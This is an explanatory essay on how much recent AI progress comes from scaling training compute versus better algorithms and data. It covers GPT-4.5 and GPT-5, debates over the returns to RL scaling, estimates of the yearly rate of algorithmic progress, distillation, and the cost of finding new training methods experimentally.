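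### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI meanwhile tried another large increase in pretraining. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow checked whether it was as good as its size implied, using Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute when the training recipe stays roughly the same. Those models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5's scores were on that trend or slightly above it. However, OpenAI had also spent almost two years improving its recipe since GPT-4, so compute may not account for all of the improvement.

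The extra pretraining produced a model that was expensive to use. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices 15 times GPT-4o's per input token and 10 times per output token. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster". GPT-4.5 could be as good as expected from its compute and still be a poor product, because reasoning training had given developers a cheaper way to improve the skills customers wanted.

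Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. In Epoch's hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If the new post-training methods are worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform as well, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million.

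Epoch suggests that OpenAI didn't spend the savings on a bigger run because scaling post-training requires many experiments and a large supply of good tasks, and both take longer to prepare for a large model. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. This explanation is an inference, since OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. Using a smaller model also didn't reduce OpenAI's overall need for compute. Epoch estimates that the company's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

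Epoch expected the pause in training compute growth to be short. If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch cites, it catches up with pretraining in eight months. After that, further increases in RL compute substantially raise total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5.

### Ord's case against RL scaling

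Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) is pessimistic about the gains from adding RL compute. In OpenAI's two o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL needs 10,000 times the compute to match what inference gains from 100 times. A later OpenAI chart, which covers the training of o1 and then o3, fits this estimate. Over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across the two models, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%.

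Scaling up RL was inexpensive while it was a tiny part of the budget. If pretraining costs $100 million and RL costs $1 million, using ten times as much RL adds $9 million. By Ord's estimate, this improves the model as much as tripling the length of its reasoning, which would triple the cost of every answer. If RL already costs $100 million, the same tenfold increase adds $900 million. A chart from xAI suggested that RL already cost as much as pretraining for its Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord expected other companies to get only one more cheap tenfold increase.

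He also suggested that the returns were poor because RL provides much less information per token than pretraining. Late in pretraining, each new token still provides about 3 bits that the model could not have predicted. An RL task with only a pass or fail result provides at most one bit for the whole attempt, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90%, the result provides about 0.47 bits. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is in the millions.

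These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord concedes that a model may not absorb all the information available in pretraining, and that graders can give partial credit. One bit about whether a proof works may also be more useful than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web page. The argument therefore applies more to the breadth of a model's abilities than to its strength in any one subject. Ord expects RL to make models very good at the tasks developers choose and to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining.

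He also objects that much of the gain comes from longer reasoning, which a company has to pay for at every use, whereas it can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users. In one comparison of a base model with its reasoning version, he found that RL improved the score a little at the same answer length, and that answers about 30 times longer improved it much more. Epoch gives RL more credit, dividing the gains evenly between training and longer reasoning. There may be no correct division, because a model without the training could not have made good use of the extra tokens.

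### How long the extra cost lasts

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that the gains from RL come largely from longer outputs, but argues that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly fivefold to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls fivefold to tenfold a year. At those rates, a 30-fold increase in cost would be reversed in one and a half to just over two years.

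Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and Ord had only a few points to measure each slope from. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of a common earlier method, though at far smaller scales than o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it used so little compute, so o1's slope may not be a good estimate of the slope for later models.

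The reply is more convincing about the price of old abilities than about the price of new ones. A customer who wants the best model available has to pay for its long reasoning now, and by the time that price falls, a better and more expensive model will be on sale. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that the most advanced systems will keep getting more expensive for long tasks while smaller models keep catching up quickly. The measured fall in price may also be partly misleading, because developers often make small models by training them to imitate large ones, and these copies tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

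Much of the fall comes from better methods, such as this imitation and training models to reason more briefly, and some comes from cheaper chips. The reply gives Ord's critics a reason to expect continued progress, but it relies on research as much as on additional compute.

A higher bill can also mean that the model is doing a larger task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes this from spending more compute on the same task. Redwood looked at tasks of the length that leading models complete half the time. The models cost roughly 3% of what a human would, and this share had not increased as the tasks grew longer. Long reasoning can therefore remain worth paying for even as the total bill rises, at least for tasks where someone can tell whether the attempt succeeded.

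### Scale in the models of 2026

Outside researchers lack public estimates of the compute behind the leading models of 2026, so they cannot check Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6 or say with any confidence how much each factor contributed to recent gains. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers began using more RL, more inference compute and longer outputs within the same few months, so researchers can't tell from the trend which of these mattered most.

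Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos in spring 2026. Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's large improvement might mark a faster trend, or might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

Better evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, after it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own models in research, though this estimate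 was very uncertain.

Compute still mattered. If it had produced 60% of each year's progress before the rate doubled, and kept growing at the same pace with the same returns, it would still produce about 30% afterward. Anthropic's researchers also use inference compute whenever they ask a model for help, so compute in the broad sense produces some of the gain from better recipes.

Progress at Anthropic sped up in the year after Ord predicted that cheap RL scaling was nearly over. He could still be right about RL compute, since new methods may have made up for slower scaling. METR also relied on Anthropic's own benchmark index, which covers easily checked tasks, where RL works best. It warned that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

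Readers can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed much of what METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers "a roadmap". Anthropic therefore has especially strong reasons to withhold the details that would show how much scale contributed.

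## How much progress comes from better algorithms and data

Researchers compare a better training recipe with a bigger training run by converting the recipe's benefit into a compute-equivalent gain, as Epoch AI did for reasoning training. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain. If an old method needs three times the compute to match a new one, a training run that uses the new method with 10²⁴ operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

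Researchers also estimate the combined gains from all improvements over time. If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls to a third each year, they call this algorithmic progress of 3× a year. The term is a little misleading because most estimates include better training data as well as better algorithms.

### Why the gain can depend on scale

A single number describes a new method only if its advantage is the same at every scale. Suppose the reducible loss of both methods follows a power law:

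old method: L − E = A × C_old^(−a)

new method: L − E = B × C_new^(−b)

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives the gain:

C_old / C_new = (A/B)^(1/b) × C_old^(1 − a/b)

On a chart with logarithmic axes, each law is a straight line and the gain is the horizontal distance between the lines. If a and b are equal, the lines are parallel, the last term disappears, and the gain is constant. If the old exponent is 0.8 times the new one, the gain grows as C_old^0.2, or tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in the old method's compute. A method with a gain of 2 in a small experiment would then have a gain of 20 in a training run 100,000 times larger. It would have no advantage in a run with 32 times less compute than the experiment.

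Methods like this are scale-dependent innovations, meaning that their benefit grows with compute. This makes it hard to separate the contributions of research and compute. If a developer adopts one of these methods and then only buys more chips, the measured gain from the method will still rise every year.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the estimate that later authors usually start from. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted Hoffmann's formula with time added, so that each year has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in parameters and text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of a little under 3× a year. Between 2014 and 2023 this would compound to about 22,000×, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold.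 On a logarithmic scale, added compute therefore made up 58% of the growth in effective compute. In a second calculation, which averaged each factor's contribution to lower prediction error, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement.

These results describe pretraining before reasoning models, and they are imprecise. The first version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, and the conference version gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

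Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks instead of using the loss. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within the same Llama family, which share a recipe and differ mainly in scale. On average, ten times the compute raised the score by about 0.39. Leading models' scores also rose by 0.30 a year beyond what compute explained. Matching that extra gain with compute alone would have required multiplying compute by about six each year.

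The estimate depended heavily on the model family. Llama 2 implied progress of 4× a year and Llama 3.1 implied 20×. In the Llama 3.1 family, ten times the compute raised the score by only about 0.28. When compute improves the score less, an improvement from other sources takes more compute to match, which raises the estimate. The team did not know why Llama 3.1 differed.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tracked the smallest amount of training compute that later models needed to match a score already reached. That amount fell by a median of 16× a year across score levels, and by about 60× a year in an average with subjective weights. These rates include gains from copying a stronger model, so they can be much faster than progress at the frontier,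 where there is no stronger model to copy.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of both Ho papers, reviewed this work for Epoch AI. His best guess was 10× a year for all training, including post-training, though he said his number might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly fall in required compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time added | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90% interval) |
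| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Combined benchmark score | Rise in scores that compute does not explain | 6× | 1× to 50× across Llama families |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Catching up with earlier scores, 2023–2025 | Trend in the least compute needed for each score | 16× to 60× measured, 20× as overall guess | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | Judgement based on earlier estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

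All four estimates suggest rapid progress, but they share data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so many trends depend on a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that one score level in the catch-up data gave a rate of 30,000× a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year.

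### Whitfill's objection

The researcher Parker Whitfill found a more basic problem with the 2024 estimate. Its formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, so models from the same year differ only in compute. But some developers have better methods than others, and the quality of their methods may be related to how much compute they use.

Comparing published models can overstate how much progress comes from better recipes. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score, but small developers publish a model only when its recipe is unusually good, so published models with a tenth of the compute score just 5 points lower than others from the same year. A statistician comparing them would conclude that ten times the compute is worth 5 points. If compute then grew tenfold in a year and scores rose by 12 points, the statistician would credit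 5 points to compute and 7 to better recipes, when compute actually added 10 and better recipes added 2.

Converting points into compute makes the error bigger. If each tenfold increase in compute appears to add 5 points, a 7-point gain looks like a 25× gain in compute. The true gain is 2 points at 10 points per tenfold increase, or about 1.6×. The estimate can also be too low if the developers with the most compute also have the best recipes.

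Ho accepted the objection to his own paper and wrote for Epoch AI that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower than his estimate. The 2025 paper avoids part of the problem by comparing models within the same family, but its result then depends on a few families that give different estimates.

### Rebuilding the gains by experiment

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the contributions of individual components. The researchers took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales the numbers passing between its layers. A better optimiser gave a gain of 1.67×, a newer way of encoding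 each token's position 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) 1.17×. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results implied that a transformer with four of the newer components reverted would need 3.55 times the compute, but it needed only 1.33 times. The older components seem to work better with each other than any one of them does in a modern network.

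The total was 7.9× with the switch to the transformer included. Published estimates for three improvements the team did not test are 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Including these would bring the total to about 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

The team then tested whether scale could explain the gap. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before the transformer. The reducible loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The ratio of these exponents is 0.72, so the transformer's advantage grows somewhat faster than in the example with 0.8. The advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. A transformer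 with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the changes since 2017 had reduced the loss at a given amount of compute without much changing how fast it fell as compute increased.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The current version of the paper accounts for a gain of 3,360×, made up as follows:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithm |
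|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. The total is equivalent to 2.1× a year and is still a factor of 6.5 below the 2024 estimate. Better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the measured exponents could explain the difference.

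The extrapolation extends the transformer line by a factor of about 65,000, from about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations for the largest transformers in the experiment to 1.3 × 10²². According to the fit, an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match an older-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²², more than a hundred million times as many as the largest LSTM run used.

Small errors in the slopes can therefore change the estimated total a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% and held the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Making the same change in a different way gave totals from 17× to 2.16 million×. The version Ho discussed in February 2026 had a total of more than 20,000× at 10²³ operations and a rate of 2.23× a year.

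The comparison could also overstate or understate the transformer's advantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But the models in the experiment saw only 128 tokens at a time, and transformers probably have a bigger advantage on longer texts.

I trust the direction of this result more than its size. The experiments show different slopes within the range they cover, and a collection of small improvements helped little at that scale. They can't establish whether the transformer was worth 50× or 5,000× in 2023.

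### How compute can look like research progress

If the slopes do differ, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithm, each trained with more compute than the last. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

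A past rate of 3× or 10× a year therefore doesn't show that researchers will find improvements of that size to today's models, or what would have happened without the data centres. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether past algorithmic improvement would have looked slower without them. On this account it would have, because a developer with little compute would have gained far less from the transformer than one with a lot. If growth in compute stalled, measured algorithmic progress would slow too.

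Scale-dependence doesn't explain all of the progress. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### The case for data

If efficiency improved 10× a year, it would have grown almost a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 uses different attention and position encoding from GPT-2 and is a mixture of experts, but it is hard to see how these changes could produce a gain that large.

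In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better training data. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He considers their architecture and training set-up practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks test. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody measures this.

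He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell. Some of that money pays doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and some pays for copies of websites where models can practise tasks.

Millidge wrote from experience and offered no measurements, but he proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute as a test. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks because the losses of models trained on different texts are not directly comparable.

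At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data had the same effect as 12.0× more compute, and six years of better model recipes had the same effect as 3.7× more. Changing both together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, compared with about 44× if the two gains were independent. The gains therefore overlap in terms of compute, although Patel and Han found that adding separate effects for data and model explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

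This is the most direct evidence for Millidge's view, but it comes from tiny models. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering may help small models most, because they have no capacity to waste on poor text. A large model might do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean collection. Patel and Han also argue that many model improvements are valuable mainly because they make large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a small experiment can't show that.

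The measured benefit of better data also depends on the test. Models trained on The Pile, a varied dataset that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did much worse than those trained on the simpler dataset from 2019. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so knowledge of patents did little to raise scores.

These results conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they seem to. The LSTM comparison measures loss on a fixed collection of web text and begins before the transformer was introduced, whereas Patel and Han measure benchmark scores from 2019, when the transformer was already in use. A new architecture could have produced most of the early reduction in loss, and better data could have produced most of the later gain in benchmark scores. For example, training on mathematics exercises may greatly improve a model's mathematics but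 barely change how well it predicts a Wikipedia article.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress in a similar way, though he says he is no expert in training language models. He credits the transformer with a very large gain and later changes to the core learning algorithm with perhaps another 10× since 2018. He separately counts methods that let models handle much longer texts, engineering that gets more out of each chip, better data, and new training stages whose benefit is hard to express as efficiency. The chip engineering can save a lot of money, but it has a ceiling because no chip can be more than fully used.

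OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, or by half every nine months. But nanochat also ran on better chips and learned from selected educational pages, while GPT-2 had learned from pages that Reddit users linked to, so we can't tell from the price alone how much of the saving came from a better algorithm.

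Data and algorithms would be hard to separate even with perfect records. A developer may use a new training method to generate synthetic exercises, and reinforcement learning needs both a working algorithm and tasks to practise on. But the distinction matters for forecasts, because gains from one can run out before gains from the other. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can improve a dataset only so much by selecting better pages from a fixed collection.

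### Distillation

A developer can also get better data from a better model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the original's training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30× in compute efficiency.

Whether training a small model to imitate a larger one counts as an efficiency gain depends on which compute is included. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ operations on a large model and 3 × 10²³ on a small copy that is nearly as good. Researchers usually count only the compute for the copy, so they record a large efficiency gain, even though the copy could not exist without the large model. The gain is real for anyone who wants that level of ability with less compute. It is less useful to a developer who wants to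 go further, because imitation alone doesn't show how to build a better model than the one being imitated.

Distillation therefore explains catch-up better than progress at the frontier. It probably accounts for some of MIRI's high figures, but not for all rapid estimates, because Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled from their 2025 paper and still estimated 6× a year. Training on synthetic data can do more than copy another model if the data is filtered. For example, a model might attempt a hard problem a hundred times, and a program could keep only the correct solutions for training the next model.

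### Small new models and large old ones

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that small recent models often beat much larger old ones, and that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly.

Small models can outperform larger, older ones, but they don't always take less compute to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has roughly a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and does much better on the MMLU exam questions, yet according to Epoch AI, both models took the same amount of compute to train. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than it took to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters.

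Many newer models outperform larger, older ones with less compute, which is evidence of better training recipes but not that scale has stopped helping. Suppose models trained with an old recipe score 40 on a small budget and 60 on a large one, while models trained with a new recipe score 65 and 80. The small new model beats the large old one, but a larger budget still adds at least 15 points under either recipe. To show that scaling is dying, Hooker would need evidence that large new models are hardly better than small new ones.

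The training recipe stays nearly the same within each Llama family, so comparing models within a family gives a rough estimate of how much compute contributes. Ten times the compute raised the capability score by about 0.46 in Llama 2 and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained about 0.55 a year from all causes, so the gain from ten times the compute matched between six and ten months of progress at the frontier.

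The same numbers support Hooker's second point, though, because the newer family gained much less from the same increase in compute. Three families are too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to show that the benefit of added compute varies. Anyone who uses training compute to measure a model's ability has to keep updating the conversion between the two. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, a threshold set at 10²⁶ operations would miss an equally capable model trained with 10²⁵ operations a year later.

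Hooker is also right that a company can spend too much on scale and too little on other improvements, a mistake OpenAI seems to have avoided with GPT-5. But a developer can use a better training recipe in large runs as well as small ones. If the recipe's benefits grow with scale, the large run gains more, so better methods can make additional compute more valuable.

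## Why new methods are mostly found by building and testing

Researchers can seldom work out a better training recipe in advance, so they change something, train a model and check whether it improved. Many of them think AI advances mostly in this way. Their view combines three claims: theory rarely predicts which change will help, small tests often don't show what will work in a large model, and finished models have abilities that nobody designed.

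Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, if small tests were reliable, researchers could find good recipes with little compute and no theory, but the large model might still behave in ways they didn't expect. The claims about theory and small tests also matter for budgets, because the number and size of the experiments researchers need depend on whether those claims are true.

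### Experiments without a theory

This view is much older than language models. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, defended it in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), their lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the main prize in computing. "Each new machine that is built is an experiment," they said. Researchers build the machine to answer a question about nature, and find the answer by watching it run. Newell and Simon's own main idea was that any system able to store and manipulate symbols in certain ways has the means for general intelligence. They said this could be false, and that only evidence could settle it.

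Newell and Simon also thought that one experiment could teach a lot, because people had designed the program and could relate its structure to its behavior. A few runs and an inspection of the program would reveal the flaw in a theorem prover, so nobody had to build 100 copies to show that it had failed. This part of their view doesn't apply well to neural networks, because training sets the parameters, and a researcher who looks at a billion of them usually can't see what went wrong. A poor result may mean that the idea was bad, or only that the learning rate was badly chosen.

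In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, complained in an award speech at the field's largest conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made real discoveries, for example in metallurgy and glassmaking, but he thought that systems used in health care needed a better foundation. He described a team whose network stopped working after a colleague changed how the software rounded numbers. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. He replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also said that the demand for theory had led most researchers to neglect neural networks for years, even though they worked.

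Rahimi never claimed that theory had produced the successful methods, so he and LeCun agreed about that. They disagreed about how much the missing explanations mattered. LeCun's examples also support Rahimi's view, since engineers later learned from thermodynamics how efficient an engine could be.

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested several versions of a transformer layer in which one set of numbers multiplies another. Some of them lowered the loss. He offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Meta's Llama models use one of these versions.

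Theory does better with changes that only make a calculation more efficient. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Some of them give mathematically the same result as an older method but use less time or memory. Researchers know in advance that such a change won't make the model worse, so they only have to check that it saves time or memory. Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute to develop.

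### Why small tests fail

Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Other methods work only at larger scale. Epoch AI suggests that training on human preferences and training for reasoning, which both later became very important, would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

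These failures may happen because a method's benefit changes with scale, or because the small test measured it badly. A researcher can fix a bad measurement without buying more compute.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found some evidence of real scale-dependence by training small models of two sizes. Methods they expected to help at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5×. Methods they expected to need more compute made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline as model size increased. This trend was in the expected direction, but those methods did not beat the baseline at either size.

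Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer as dependent on compute, but it is a less clear case. In the original paper's translation tests, it matched or beat the best earlier systems with roughly a twentieth of their training compute. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in that paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/15,000 of the number used to train Chinchilla. These small experiments were enough to show that the transformer was better, but not how much better it would become.

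### How many settings to try

Lourie and colleagues argue that bad measurement explains much of the trouble. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using many random combinations of learning rate and other settings. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results and checked it on models with up to 268 million parameters. With four combinations at each size, no law was visible. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, they found a law, but it predicted the larger models' results poorly. The law was accurate only with 256.

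Small models need so many tries because good settings are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find at least one of these configurations 28% of the time in the smaller model and 73% of the time in the larger one. If a researcher compares two designs on the smaller model with four tries each, the difference between their results may be mostly due to luck.

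More tries also help less in a small model. Lourie and colleagues expect the remaining error to shrink as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random tries and γ is the effective number of settings, meaning the number that independently affect the loss near its best value. Halving the error takes four times as many tries if γ is 4, but only 1.4 times as many if γ is 1, as it was in their larger models.

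By Lourie and colleagues' figures, one training run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, so 256 tries at the smallest size take less than half a percent of that compute. Other choices mattered less than the number of tries. Lowering the learning rate during training made predictions far more accurate, but all six ways of counting parameters gave a reasonable law. A law can fit the loss well and still give the wrong model size for a compute budget, so this result is consistent with Pearce and Song, who attributed Kaplan's error to parameter counting.

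Newell and Simon's remark about the 100 copies seems to apply less well to small neural networks, because a researcher learns very little from a single failed run, and even 16 may not be enough.

### The normalisation test

To show what careful small experiments can do, Lourie and colleagues revisited the question of where to put normalisation, the step that rescales the numbers passing through a network. The original transformer normalised after each layer's output was added to the running total (post-norm). In 2018, other researchers moved the step in front of each layer (pre-norm), which made training more stable. A 2019 study found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of data. Most researchers accepted pre-norm only in 2020, after a mathematical analysis showed that it gives better-behaved updates at the start of training. Moving this step gave the largest single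 gain in Gundlach and colleagues' tests of modern components, so the wrong choice would have given up a large improvement.

Lourie and colleagues trained 1,151 small post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models, each with at most 134 million parameters. By their conversion, the training used as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model. The pre-norm models were easier to tune at every size, and their loss fell faster with compute over the range tested.

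The extrapolation was less clear, because post-norm won at some larger size when each design's curve was fitted with its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both curves shared one. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm because it did better at the sizes they had data for and because a design that is hard to tune is worse in practice. Their reasons are sensible, but they already knew the accepted answer. A stronger test would use small models to choose between two designs before anyone had trained large versions of either.

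The case study weakens, but doesn't refute, the claim that small tests can't settle what works at scale. The largest model that Lourie and colleagues trained has about 10,000 times fewer parameters than Kimi K3. Their method also assumes that two models with the same loss have the same abilities, which holds only if both learned from the same data. So a developer can't use it to choose a dataset, and much recent progress seems to have come from better data.

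### Carrying settings to a larger model

Good settings for a small model may not suit a large one, and trying hundreds of settings on the large model would cost too much. One solution is to change how the network is set up so that the same settings work best at every size. In a wider network, each unit adds up more inputs, so an update of the same size changes its output more. Maximal update parametrisation, which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for this. With the usual optimisers, it divides the learning rate of the inner layers by 16 when the network becomes 16 times wider. Yang and colleagues derived the rule from a mathematical analysis of very wide networks, so in this case developers did learn what to change from theory.

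Another solution, which DeepSeek used, is to measure the best learning rate and batch size in several small models, fit a scaling law to those values and extend it to larger models.

Lourie and colleagues report that many such methods work reasonably well, probably because large models tolerate imperfect settings. They tried to model in more detail how the best settings change with size, but had no consistent success, and assuming that the settings stay the same was already hard to beat.

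### What the search costs

Among the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that required significant compute, the number of operations used in the original experiments rose 2.53× a year. Computation per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so spending on the experiments behind a new method roughly doubled each year.

Most of these experiments were still small. Barnett calculated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible under a separate limit of eight H100s, a chip common in AI data centres. He concluded that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

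But his figures leave out failed experiments and the later work of confirming a method in larger models, and these could easily cost more than the experiments in the paper. A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives some idea of how common failures are. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors, and from an AI model's assessment, that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

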